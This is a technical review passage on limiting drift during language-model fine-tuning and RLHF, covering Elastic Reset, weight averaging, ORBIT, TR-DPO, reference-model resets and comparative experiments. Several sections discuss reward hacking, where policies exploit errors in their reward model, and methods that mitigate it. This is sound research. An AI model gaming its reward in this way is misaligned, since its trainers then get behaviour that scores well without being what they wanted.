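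The KL baseline also differed from the usual one because its reference was a separate language model trained on English text, which can keep the English fluent without making it a faithful translation. Resetting the model to the EMA without returning the EMA to θ₀ scored 32.9 and 36.3, so the third step of the algorithm made no difference in this experiment.

### Film reviews

The second experiment used a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model with extra training on film reviews. The model had to complete a review as positively as possible, and a classifier scored the sentiment from 0 to 1. Noukhovitch and colleagues measured drift by perplexity on real reviews. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

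The initial model scored 0.489 for sentiment, with a perplexity of 32.45. PPO with β = 0.1 reached 0.596 and 33.45, and Elastic Reset with β = 0.001 reached 0.611 and 33.32. NLPO, which stops the policy from choosing tokens to which an older copy of itself assigns low probability, reached 0.558 and 33.12. The differences between PPO and Elastic Reset are smaller than the reported uncertainties. Their trade-off curves differ more clearly, with Elastic Reset drifting less at each level of reward.

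This experiment also provides the paper's most direct evidence that resets can replace a KL penalty. Without a penalty (β = 0), Elastic Reset roughly matched PPO's best results with one, whereas PPO without one drifted so far that most of its curve lay outside the graph's range. Elastic Reset with a small penalty worked best. A stronger penalty improved PPO's trade-off between reward and drift but slowed the rise in reward, so part of the advantage of resets is that they reach a given trade-off sooner.

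Resetting only to the EMA did better at low reward because it preserved more progress, while resetting fully to θ₀ did better at high reward because it allowed less drift. Combining the two outperformed either alone.

### A technical assistant

The largest experiment trained LLaMA-7B to answer technical questions from Stack Exchange, using a reward model trained to predict which answers got more upvotes. The initial model had already undergone supervised training on the site's text. PPO and Elastic Reset both used a KL penalty with β = 0.02, so the comparison measures what resets add to that penalty. Training used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and the running average covered only those weights.

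| Measure | Initial model | PPO | Elastic Reset |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gain in reward | 0 | 0.81 ± 0.06 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Perplexity on Stack Exchange | 4.43 | 4.62 | 4.57 |
| HumanEval, one attempt (%) | 11.0 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| HumanEval, ten attempts (%) | 12.7 | 10.7 | 13.0 |

The model trained with PPO lost more than a quarter of its single-attempt score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, while the model trained with Elastic Reset lost none. This difference matters more than the small one in perplexity because the reward did not directly measure programming skill. However, programming is close to the subject of the training questions, and no one tested the model's French, which is less related to them.

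The uncertainties in the table come from scoring with three reward models, so they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs. Those reward models learned from the same kind of data and may share errors. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that scoring a policy with the reward it trained on can hide over-optimisation, which would affect all three experiments.

### Averaging at fixed intervals

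In supervised fine-tuning, a trainer can average the weights with θ₀ several times during the run. Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Soup to go* for models that learn a series of tasks and must not forget the earlier ones. In a run of T steps, the trainer chooses a fraction p and, after every pT steps, averages the current weights with those from before the current task.

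Kleiman and colleagues drew partly on L2 regression, and the connection is easy to see. A separate L2-SP step multiplies each weight's distance from θ₀ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the penalty strength. An equal average halves that distance. Averaging every k steps therefore pulls about as hard as a continuous penalty with

(1 − ηλ)^k = ½, or ηλ ≈ 0.69/k.

For k = 2,000, ηλ is about 0.00035. Averaging has the advantage of needing θ₀ only once every 2,000 steps, so θ₀ can stay in cheap storage the rest of the time. Like L2-SP, averaging doesn't depend on what the training data cover.

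Averaging the weights with θ₀ repeatedly during training keeps the model much closer to θ₀ than averaging once at the end. Suppose training always moves the weights by a distance d between averages, in the same direction. With equal averaging, the model is 0.5d from θ₀ after the first average and 0.75d after the second, and no later average leaves it more than d away. Without averaging, ten intervals would take it to 10d, and a single equal average at the end would leave it at 5d. The same limit applies to useful changes, so the model can't learn a task that requires a movement of 5d unless the trainer averages less often.

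Repeating the average does not always improve results. In an RLHF comparison described in a later section, a moving-average baseline did worse than a single final average.

### ORBIT: averaging when the model has gone too far

A fixed schedule doesn't adjust to how fast the model is drifting. In *ORBIT*, Verma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) instead average whenever the distance from θ₀ passes a threshold. They trained Gemma3-1B, a small chat model from Google, to recommend products. It reads codes for the items a customer has reviewed on Amazon and writes a four-token code for the next item. This training is unusually destructive. Within 2,000 steps, the model's average score on eight language and reasoning tests fell from 35.7 to about 15, roughly the level of guessing. When they averaged the finished recommender with the original model, no ratio they tried kept both language and recommendation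 skills at a useful level.

After each update, ORBIT computes the share of weights whose sign differs from their initial sign. If this share exceeds a threshold of 0.7% or 0.75%, ORBIT averages the current weights with the initial ones and checks again. The new weights for the product codes have no meaningful starting values, so ORBIT leaves them out of both the check and the averaging. The task loss has no KL penalty.

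Counting changed signs is a crude way to measure distance. A weight that falls from 0.80 to 0.01 doesn't count, while one that goes from 0.001 to −0.001 does. Averaging a weight once with its original value may not restore its sign. For example, 0.01 and −0.03 average to −0.01. Verma and colleagues prove that repeated averaging restores every sign after a finite number of rounds, though in practice one average was always enough to get below the threshold. They chose to count sign changes after finding that the count correlated with language scores across checkpoints from one run.

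The table shows the language score, then the percentage of cases in which the customer's actual next item was among ten suggestions. For each averaging method, it shows the checkpoint that best balances the two.

| Method | Sports | Toys | Beauty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 35.7 / 0 | 35.7 / 0 | 35.7 / 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.5 / 3.76 | 15.6 / 6.57 | 15.7 / 6.06 |
| L2 penalty toward θ₀ | 15.8 / 3.53 | 15.7 / 6.09 | 15.8 / 5.49 |
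| Average every 3,000 steps | 26.7 / 2.32 | 20.3 / 4.26 | 32.7 / 1.63 |
| Average every 2,000 steps | 30.3 / 2.15 | 28.6 / 4.36 | 26.4 / 3.64 |
| ORBIT, 0.75% threshold | 29.0 / 2.58 | 30.9 / 4.55 | 25.3 / 4.37 |
| ORBIT, 0.7% threshold | 28.9 / 2.42 | 31.0 / 4.40 | 30.5 / 3.90 |

At the 0.7% threshold, ORBIT prevented 66 to 76% of the loss in language ability but kept only about two-thirds of the recommender's accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning kept almost no language ability. The L2 penalty barely changed the language score, so the strength in the table (λ = 0.0001) was probably too weak for a fair test.

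The evidence that a distance trigger beats a fixed schedule is weaker. With the 1-billion-parameter model, ORBIT balanced language and recommendation performance better than the fixed schedule on all three product categories. With a 4-billion-parameter model, tested only on sports products, the two were nearly tied. ORBIT scored 47.9 for language and 2.58% for recommendations, while averaging every 2,000 steps scored 48.1 and 2.54%.

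Unlike a fixed schedule, ORBIT's averaged often at first, then less often, and settled at about one average every 3,000 steps. Both methods needed far more frequent averages than Kleiman and colleagues had used. An interval of 2,000 steps is 1% of a 200,000-step run, whereas theirs were more than 10%. If a model forgets nearly everything in 2,000 steps, a first average a tenth of the way through the run would come much too late.

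### Lost progress

Every reset loses some of what the model has learned on the new task. In the translation game, task performance took up to 5,000 steps to recover after the first reset, a tenth of the run. The recommenders trained with averaging ran for up to 200,000 steps, four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and still recommended less accurately. Extra training did not help the ordinary recommender, so the added steps were a drawback of averaging rather than an unfair advantage.

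A partial reset loses less progress, but it can preserve unwanted behavior the model has learned. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In iterated RLHF, trainers collect new preferences on the latest policy's answers, train a new reward model and then train the policy again. The experiments ran four such rounds on a 410-million-parameter model, with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001) and a much larger reward model in place of human judges.

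The experiments started each round from the original SFT model, the last policy, or an average of the last policy and the model it had started from. Going back to the SFT model was robust, but it limited how far the policy could improve. With the other two starting points, the policy often failed to recover if it had learned to exploit the reward model in an early round. WARP might have the same problem, because its repeated rounds also return only partway to their starting point.

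In Elastic Reset's ablations, full resets led to less drift than resets to the EMA on film reviews at high reward but more drift in the translation game, so the results don't settle which kind of reset is safer. The reward model usually stays the same in Elastic Reset, so after a full reset the policy may find the same exploit again.

### Stale optimiser state

Adam stores two running averages, one of the gradients, called momentum, and one of their squares. Neither Elastic Reset's algorithm nor ORBIT's includes a step that clears these averages. After a reset, the momentum still points in the direction the old weights were moving. At Adam's usual settings, gradients from before the reset make up only 10% of the momentum after 22 steps, but they still make up 37% of the average of squares after 1,000 steps. This should matter little when resets are 20,000 steps apart, and more when the weights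 are averaged every 2,000 steps.

*Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach, 2023) studied game-playing agents whose training target changes at regular intervals. Across 12 Atari games, the cosine similarity between Adam's momentum and the new gradient averaged 0.389 just before a change and −0.002 just after it, so the momentum no longer gave useful information about direction. Clearing Adam's running averages of the gradient (the momentum) and the squared gradient at each change improved the agents' median score for every interval tested except an interval of one step.

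In those experiments the objective changed while the weights stayed the same. A weight reset does the opposite, so the old momentum could be more useful after a small reset than it was in the games. Clearing Adam's averages also makes its next step move every weight by almost the full learning rate, however small the gradient, so a trainer may need to lower the learning rate briefly.

### Choosing the interval

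Noukhovitch and colleagues chose when to reset by watching for signs of overfitting, and they warn that the method is sensitive to this choice. But on film reviews, resetting every 10, 17, 26 or 35 epochs gave nearly the same trade-off curve between reward and drift. The interval seems mainly to determine where on that curve the policy sits at a given moment. Stopping just after a reset gives less drift and less reward than stopping just before the next one, so the trainer also has to decide when to end the run.

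A distance threshold still needs tuning. On beauty products, raising ORBIT's threshold from 0.7% to 0.75% lowered the language score from 30.5 to 25.3. When Verma and colleagues used ordinary weight distance as the trigger on sports products, a threshold of 50 kept all the language ability but only a third of the recommendation accuracy, while a threshold of 500 kept no language ability. They tested no thresholds in between, where ordinary distance might work as well as counting signs.

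The effect of Elastic Reset's decay rate depends on how often the code updates the average. The film-review runs used a decay of 0.995 and reset about every 22,000 gradient updates. If the average was updated at every gradient update, θ₀ would contribute essentially nothing to it by the time of a reset, and the reset would only smooth out the last few hundred updates. But in a separate test on the same task, the averaged model's reward rose only slightly until the policy's reward was near its maximum, which implies that the average changed much more slowly. Updating it once per epoch would fit that result better, and θ₀ would then still make up 92% of the average after 17 epochs. The same decay rate can therefore produce light smoothing or an almost complete reset, so anyone copying the published value would need to check which one their code performs.

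## Updating the reference model during training

A KL penalty holds the policy near the initial model only while the reference model stays fixed, and several training methods update the reference. They keep the KL term, or the implicit one in direct preference optimisation (DPO), but periodically copy the current policy into the reference or let the reference follow the policy as a running average. These methods aim to let the policy move far from θ₀ over the course of training, but only a little at a time.

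### How far repeated resets can take a policy

As shown earlier, training to convergence with a fixed reference gives

π_new(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

If the trainer makes π_new the reference and trains to convergence again, the second round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) once more. After K rounds,

π_K(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(K·r(x,y)/β),

where π₀ is the initial model. This is also the exact solution for a single round with a coefficient of β/K.

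Suppose the initial model gives a correct response 1% of the time, the reward is 1 for that response and 0 for everything else, and β is 0.5.

| Rounds | Equivalent fixed β | Probability of the correct response | KL from that round's reference (nats) | KL from the initial model (nats) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.50 | 7% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 36% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 80% | 0.42 | 3.20 |
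| 4 | 0.13 | 97% | 0.12 | 4.32 |

No round moves the policy more than 0.42 nats from its reference, but after three rounds the policy is 3.2 nats from the initial model. That is almost four times the sum of the three steps, because KL divergences don't add up the way distances do. Over more rounds, the total approaches 4.6 nats, where training with no penalty would end. With rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps each round's divergence below 1/β, but the limit on the total after K rounds is K/β, so resets alone put no fixed limit on drift from the initial model.

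Resets also remove the limit a fixed reference places on reward, which is usually why trainers use them. But starting with a smaller β could raise that limit just as far. If every round reached its optimum, the two approaches would end at the same policy, so any advantage of resets has to come from the path the policy takes during training.

### DPO and its implicit penalty

DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, starts from the exact solution above, rearranged to give the reward:

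r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, the difference in reward is

m = β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)],

and DPO minimises −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The reference model is inside the loss, and β plays the same part as in a KL penalty.

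Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, proposed moving that reference and called the result TR-DPO, for "trust region". The soft update blends the policy's weights into the reference,

θ_ref ← αθ + (1−α)θ_ref,

so α here is the share that comes from the current policy. The hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. They made the same change to two related losses, IPO and KTO.

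Their reason has to do with the shape of the loss. The DPO gradient for one pair is

−β σ(−m) ∇log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)].

The factor σ(−m) is 0.5 at the start of training and falls as the policy learns to separate the two responses, reaching 0.018 at m = 4. It also multiplies both terms of the loss's second derivative, so the loss flattens too. Meanwhile, DPO often makes both responses less likely, the rejected one faster, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset. Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesise that the flat loss makes this shift hard to reverse once it starts. Copying the policy into the reference model resets m to zero and restores the curvature.

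I'd expect part of this to work differently, on the evidence of the formula itself.

The reference model affects the gradient only through the weight σ(−m), so a reset doesn't change the direction in which any pair pushes the policy. It restores full weight to pairs the policy already ranks correctly, so training keeps widening gaps that ordinary DPO would have stopped widening. This explains why the policy drifts faster and for longer, but not why the drift would favour the preferred responses.

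The measurements suggest this is true. In a toy problem with nine possible sequences, DPO moved probability onto sequences outside the training pair, and both kinds of update reduced this shift. Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared runs of Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, that ended with the same KL divergence from the SFT model. Preferred and rejected responses were both more likely after TR-DPO than after DPO, so less probability had moved to other text.

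### What TR-DPO gained

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, starting either from the pretrained model with some supervised training or from Meta's finished chat model. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

| Method | Pretrained start: AlpacaEval 2 | Pretrained start: Arena-Hard | Chat start: AlpacaEval 2 | Chat start: Arena-Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
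| Before preference training | 8.5 | 3.2 | 24.9 | 19.1 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| TR-DPO, soft (α = 0.8) | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
| TR-DPO, hard (τ = 32) | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

The gains are large when training starts from the pretrained model and small when it starts from the chat model. They are probably somewhat overstated, because the DPO figures come from another group's paper, whose setup Gorbatovski and colleagues copied. These values of α and τ were also the best of those they tried on AlpacaEval, the same benchmark used to measure the gains.

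GPT-4 scored Pythia 2.8B models' answers to 150 provocative prompts, and the scores were plotted against the models' KL from the SFT model. At low divergence, DPO and TR-DPO scored about the same. At higher divergence, DPO's quality fell while TR-DPO's kept rising to a higher peak, and lowering β in ordinary DPO didn't reproduce this. TR-DPO therefore makes drift less harmful to answer quality without reducing the drift itself. Its best models were further from the SFT model than DPO's.

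The chat model mostly kept its older skills. Its average score on a mixture of benchmarks was 74.7 before preference training, 75.7 after DPO, 76.1 after soft TR-DPO and 75.7 after hard TR-DPO. Some individual scores changed much more. The MATH score, for example, was 61.0 before preference training, 65.2 after DPO and 51.6 after hard TR-DPO. Some of the subtests are tiny (every WinoGrande score is 0, 25 or 50), so it's hard to say how much of this is noise.

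A reference model that is updated during training also has to stay in memory, whereas a trainer can compute a fixed reference's probabilities for the whole dataset once and then unload it. Training with an updated reference took 3 to 4% longer than DPO runs that kept their fixed reference in memory.

### Doubts about the update settings

For the Pythia models, Gorbatovski and colleagues recommend resetting the reference model every 512 steps (τ = 512). Their dialogue dataset has 160,800 pairs, or about 1,256 steps at a batch size of 128, so the reference changes only twice. Their summarisation dataset gives 573 steps, so the reference changes once, 61 steps from the end, when the learning rate has decayed to about an eighth of its peak. GPT-4 preferred the 6.9-billion-parameter TR-DPO model's summaries to DPO's by 49.4% to 41.0%. That is a surprisingly big effect for one late reset, but with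 500 comparisons it is only about two standard errors. At 12 billion parameters, DPO did slightly better.

The paper describes the soft update as happening at every step. At α = 0.1, the reference would then trail a steadily moving policy by nine steps, about as far as a reference replaced every 16 steps, which trails by 7.5 on average. The two settings should behave alike, but the soft update scored 17.2 on AlpacaEval and the 16-step replacement scored 26.4. The most likely explanation is that the code blended the weights much less often than the paper describes. Anyone copying α = 0.6 or 0.8 into a loop that updates at every step would get a reference less than one step behind the policy, which would barely constrain it. WARP's average, by comparison, trails by about 100 steps.

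### Resets in a long reasoning run

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* updated the reference model for a different reason, which was to keep a long training process going. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following in eight consecutive runs. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they replaced the reference model with a copy of a recent policy and cleared the optimiser's running averages.

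The first two runs provide the clearest evidence. Training became unstable near the end of the first run, and when the team extended that run, scores on programming-contest problems dropped sharply. The second run used the same setup but began with a reset, and its validation scores kept improving. Later resets are harder to interpret because other things changed at about the same time. The team added the instruction-following data in the third run, penalised answers that never ended in the fourth and fifth, doubled the number of responses per prompt in the sixth and seventh, and doubled the context window in the eighth.

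Even the second run doesn't isolate the effect of resetting the reference model, because the team also cleared the optimiser's state, which could have helped by itself. Asadi and colleagues found that clearing Adam's running averages improved game-playing agents when the objective changed but the weights stayed the same, as they do in a reference reset.

It's also puzzling that a penalty with β = 0.0001 should need resetting. By the formula above, it imposes practically no ceiling on reward. NVIDIA's explanation is that the KL term came to dominate the loss, and the way they estimated KL may help to explain how. For each sampled response, the estimate is

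ρ − log ρ − 1, with ρ = π_ref/π.

Its average is the KL divergence, but its value for a single sample can be enormous when the reference assigns the text a much higher probability than the policy does. When ρ reaches 10,000, the penalty's gradient has a weight of about 1 even at this β, comparable to that of a typical reward signal. Such samples should be rare, but sampling at a high temperature, as NVIDIA did, makes them more common. Resetting the reference returns every ratio to 1, so it may fix this numerical problem as well as permit more drift, but the team didn't test this.

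The final model improved greatly on all five kinds of task. It was trained on those same five kinds, so the results give little evidence of how much the extra drift harmed its performance on other tasks.

### Resets against a weaker penalty

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested the equivalence between K rounds at β and one round at β/K. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using the smaller models to provide the reward and the large model to detect when a policy was exploiting errors in its own reward model. The table shows how often the large model preferred a policy's summary to a reference summary.

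| Model | SFT only | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped a lot in three of the four cases. For Pythia 1B, the team searched values of β from 0.03 to 0.08 with the fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. Six rounds at 0.3 have the same theoretical optimum as one round at 0.05, which is within the searched range, but no β with the fixed reference matched the resets. They also tried keeping the original reference and using a coefficient of β/i in round i, which in theory has the same optimum as resets at every stage. This beat a constant β but fell short of resets.

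So the route matters, at least here. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to how sharply the reward peaks around the policy. After each reset, the gradient is large and reward climbs quickly. Once reward levels off, the gradient shrinks. As it shrinks, small random changes to the weights reduce reward less, and the reward model's error on the policy's current responses falls. The next round then starts in a region where the reward model is more reliable, and the new reference keeps the policy near that region, which a declining penalty does not do.

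Their theory links sharp peaks to errors. Suppose the true reward differs by at most a between two similar responses, while the reward model's scores for them differ by more than b, with b > a. The reward model must be wrong about such a pair. If pairs like this make up a share p of those the policy produces, the reward model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

2[σ(b) − σ(a)]² p.

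With a = 0.5, b = 3 and p = 10%, that is 0.02 nats. A policy on a flat peak produces fewer such pairs. The proof assumes continuous responses with Gaussian noise, but text is discrete. A reward model can also be wrong over a wide, flat region, and a flat peak offers no protection there.

If flatness is what matters, penalising the size of the gradient should work too. The team tested this without a KL term on AlpacaFarm, a general instruction dataset, using Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The gradient penalty won 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% of comparisons, while an ordinary KL penalty with a fixed reference won 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%. Reference resets won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2%, so they had no consistent advantage over a fixed reference on this task. Resets also need many more gradient steps, because the gradient shrinks only after reward has stopped rising.

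The results in the table also conflict with those of Gorbatovski and colleagues, who found a modest advantage for TR-DPO on the same summarisation task with the same 2.8-billion-parameter model. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that DPO gains nothing from resets because it has no reward model whose sharp peaks a policy could exploit. That would explain their result but not the earlier gains on Llama. The studies used different judges and tuning, and the effect may be small for DPO on this task.

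### Coverage collapse

A second explanation doesn't depend on errors in the reward. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, assume that the reward is exactly what the trainer wants and ask how many steps it takes to maximise it. They measure a policy's coverage by

C = average over prompts of 1/π(best responses | x),

the average number of samples needed to see a best response. A model that finds one in every six tries has C = 6. Lower is better.

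One would hope that a policy starting with good coverage learns quickly, but the plain policy gradient can destroy that coverage. If each response y has its own adjustable score, and the policy turns scores into probabilities with a softmax, the gradient for that score is

π(y)[r(y) − J],

where J is the average reward. Suppose response A has a reward of 1 and a probability of 10%, B has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 50%, and thousands of worthless responses share the other 40%. Then J is 0.55. The gradient is 0.045 for A and 0.175 for B. B's score rises so much faster that A's *probability* falls, although A is the best response and the average reward is going up. A's gradient contains its own probability as a factor, so the rarer A becomes, the more slowly it can recover.

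Huang and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt and prove that getting within ε of the maximum reward takes a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε, even though the initial model finds the best response at least one time in six. The proof uses exact gradients, so sampling noise doesn't cause the slowdown. A KL penalty toward the initial model doesn't help at any strength, because it has to be weak to allow nearly optimal reward, and a weak penalty takes effect only after coverage has collapsed.

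Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty in every round. If each round reaches its exact solution, every best response becomes more likely each time, and after K rounds the shortfall in reward is at most

β log(C₀)/K,

where C₀ is the initial model's coverage. The central theorem allows for rounds that are only approximately solved. It requires the policy at the end of each round to be within

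1/[64 C₀ K² log(eK)]

nats of that round's exact solution. The shortfall is then at most β log(2C₀)/K, and for most prompts the policy never becomes less than half as likely as the initial model to give a best response.

These conditions are demanding. With C₀ = 100 and ten rounds, the tolerance is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats, and "most prompts" means at least 72% of them. Huang and colleagues show that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO can meet the tolerance in a number of steps that grows as 1/ε³ instead of exponentially. To show this, they assume that training adjusts only a linear layer on top of frozen features and that the reward is linear in those features. They also treat a whole response as a single choice, and they deliberately constructed the slow case, so their analysis doesn't show how often coverage collapses in real language models.

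Still, its practical advice to use a stronger penalty than a fixed reference would permit, and to train long enough between resets, agrees with what Ackermann and colleagues found by experiment. Huang and colleagues point out that common recipes take only one to four gradient steps on each batch, which is probably too few to solve a round well.

Coverage is narrower than retained ability because it concerns only the responses that score best on the training prompts. A policy could keep perfect coverage of maths answers and lose its ability to write French. If the highest-scoring response exploits a faulty reward model, the theorem guarantees that the policy will find it.

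### Updating too often

Gorbatovski and colleagues found that updating the reference too often can hurt results. With α = 0.9, or with hard updates less than 16 steps apart, training and the resulting text became unstable, and they left those runs out of their tables. On Pythia 2.8B, when the reference was replaced every 64 steps, TR-DPO lost 51.0% of comparisons with DPO and won 29.6%. At the same interval, KTO lost 88.0% of comparisons with its fixed-reference version and won 2.6%. KTO also did badly with a single reset at step 1,024, so frequent updates aren't its only problem. The best interval ranged from 32 steps for Llama to 512 or more for Pythia.

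In the extreme case, the trainer copies the policy into the reference before every step. The KL term and its gradient are then both zero at each update, so the penalty has no effect at any β. In DPO, m is always zero, so every pair gets the same weight however well the policy has learned it, and the gap can keep widening until training ends.

One remedy is to limit the reference's own distance from the initial model. The trainer can stop updating the reference once its KL from π₀ reaches a set value, after which it acts as an ordinary fixed reference. A smoother version keeps a second, weaker penalty toward π₀, so that each round maximises the average of

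r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − β₀ log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)].

If the current reference is π₀ tilted by exp(t·r), the exact solution is π₀ tilted by exp(t′·r), with

t′ = (βt + 1)/(β + β₀).

Starting from t = 0, repeated rounds raise t to 1/β₀ and no further. In the example at the start of this section, a second penalty with β₀ = 0.2 would hold the correct response at 60% no matter how many resets followed. A fixed penalty of 0.2 would give the same result, so the second penalty restores the limit on reward along with the limit on drift. Compared with a fixed penalty, the moving reference adds control over the size of each step.

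Both penalties still act only on the training prompts. Kimi K2 appears to combine a moving reference with a restraint that reaches further. According to Huang and colleagues, its reinforcement learning minimises

(β log[π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] − [r(x,y) − r̄(x)])²,

where π_t is the policy at the start of the current round and r̄ is its average reward on the prompt. Nothing in this loss refers to the initial model. The loss on high-quality pretraining text described earlier does not refer to it either, but it does give the policy a reason to keep predicting text that the prompts leave out.

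## Experiments that compare the methods side by side

Most experiments so far compare one of these methods with plain fine-tuning or a KL penalty. Each uses its own model, data and tests, so their scores can't be used to rank the methods. A few studies have each applied several methods to the same model and the same new data. Their rankings conflict, partly because they used different rules to choose each method's settings.

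### The alignment tax on a small chat model

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* has the broadest comparison for RLHF. The team applied the rejection sampling described earlier to OpenLLaMA-3B, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. Each of the ten rounds had 2,048 prompts, with 32 responses per prompt. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while common-sense accuracy rose at first and then fell.

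To test most of the restraints, the team collected the best responses from the whole run and trained θ₀ on them again, once for each method and strength. They compared:

- early stopping, after 2, 4, 6 or 8 rounds of the original run
- L1 and L2 penalties on the distance from θ₀, at five strengths each
- LoRA, at several ranks
- distillation, which here penalises the squared difference between the two models' outputs, at three strengths
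- a moving average of the weights during training
- a single average with θ₀ at the end, for α from 0 to 1.

With a weight penalty, the objective to maximise is

E[r(x,y)] − λ‖θ − θ₀‖.

The paper prints a plus sign before λ, which would reward drift. The L1 version adds up the absolute changes in the weights, so it pulls every weight back equally hard, however far it has moved. As a result, weights that matter little to the new task tend to stay exactly where they started.

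Every method reduced the alignment tax but gave up some reward. The final average had a better trade-off curve than nearly all the other methods on all three groups of tests.

The comparison was somewhat uneven, though. Averaging could produce many more points on its curve than a penalty could, because a new α needs no new training run. The three distillation strengths were spaced 100-fold apart, so the best setting could easily lie between them. The restrained runs also learned from a fixed set of responses, most of which an earlier policy had written. That is closer to supervised fine-tuning than to reinforcement learning, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting. The ranking might change for a policy that trains on its own samples.

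The evidence also comes from a single 3-billion-parameter model, and the team judged alignment with a learned reward model. The team used other evaluators in its tests on 7-billion-parameter models, but those tests covered only variants of model averaging.

#### Against a KL penalty

A separate test used PPO with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger coefficients reduced forgetting somewhat, but model averaging gave a much better trade-off. This is consistent with InstructGPT's finding that a stronger KL penalty was a poor way to recover old skills.

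This comparison leaves out weaker penalties because training kept failing. In more than 20 runs, policies with a coefficient below 0.05 collapsed before reaching their highest reward, suddenly refusing to answer or stopping mid-sentence. The PPO model that the team averaged therefore probably had a KL penalty too. If so, the result suggests that a mild penalty followed by averaging works better than a stronger penalty alone, but it provides little evidence about averaging without a penalty.

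#### Against replay

OpenLLaMA's pretraining data are public, so the team could also test replay. They added pretraining text to the RLHF data, in amounts ranging from a quarter to four times the size of the RLHF data. Replay did better than model averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation.

The reading tests were SQuAD and DROP. OpenAI used DROP and the second version of SQuAD to show that replay worked better than a stronger KL penalty, so replay's good results in the two studies overlap on reading comprehension. InstructGPT also recovered much of its translation score with replay, so the poor translation result here doesn't hold in general.

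The paper suggests that the replayed sample was too small to cover every ability. The RLHF data came to 400 million tokens, and the largest setting replayed four times that, 1.6 billion tokens, or about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion tokens of pretraining text. (The paper gives 0.03%, which is the figure for equal amounts of old and new text.) Coverage may well matter for a rare skill such as translating French. But Bethune and colleagues prevented most of the rise in pretraining loss with far less old text, so a small sample can't be the whole explanation. The starting model may also matter. θ₀ had already trained on conversations, and its scores define the tax. Averaging pulls the policy toward θ₀, while replay pulls it toward the distribution of raw pretraining text.

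### When averaging forgot more than plain fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result for averaging. They taught two models facts about 200 invented authors, then measured the average change on four older tests of common sense, general knowledge and instruction following. The last row shows FINCH, their own method.

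| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts (%) | Qwen3-4B: older tests (points) | Llama-3-8B: new facts (%) | Llama-3-8B: older tests (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Initial model | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Low learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| L2 penalty toward θ₀ | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| Average with θ₀, α = 0.5 | 82.5 | −15.7 | 80.8 | −20.2 |
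| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

Averaging with the initial model appears to double the forgetting on Llama, but the way the team chose settings probably explains much of this. They fixed α at 0.5, tried six learning rates, and for most methods kept the checkpoint that did best on the new facts. Halving the task vector normally loses some of the new learning, so that rule favours a run with a learning rate high enough that half the weight change still teaches the facts. Such a run could forget far more than an ordinary fine-tuning run, even after averaging.

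The other possibility is that the averaging path passes through poor models, as it does between OpenThinker3 and its starting model. Varying α on the ordinary run would distinguish the two explanations. The table shows only that fixing α and tuning everything else for the new task is a bad way to use averaging.

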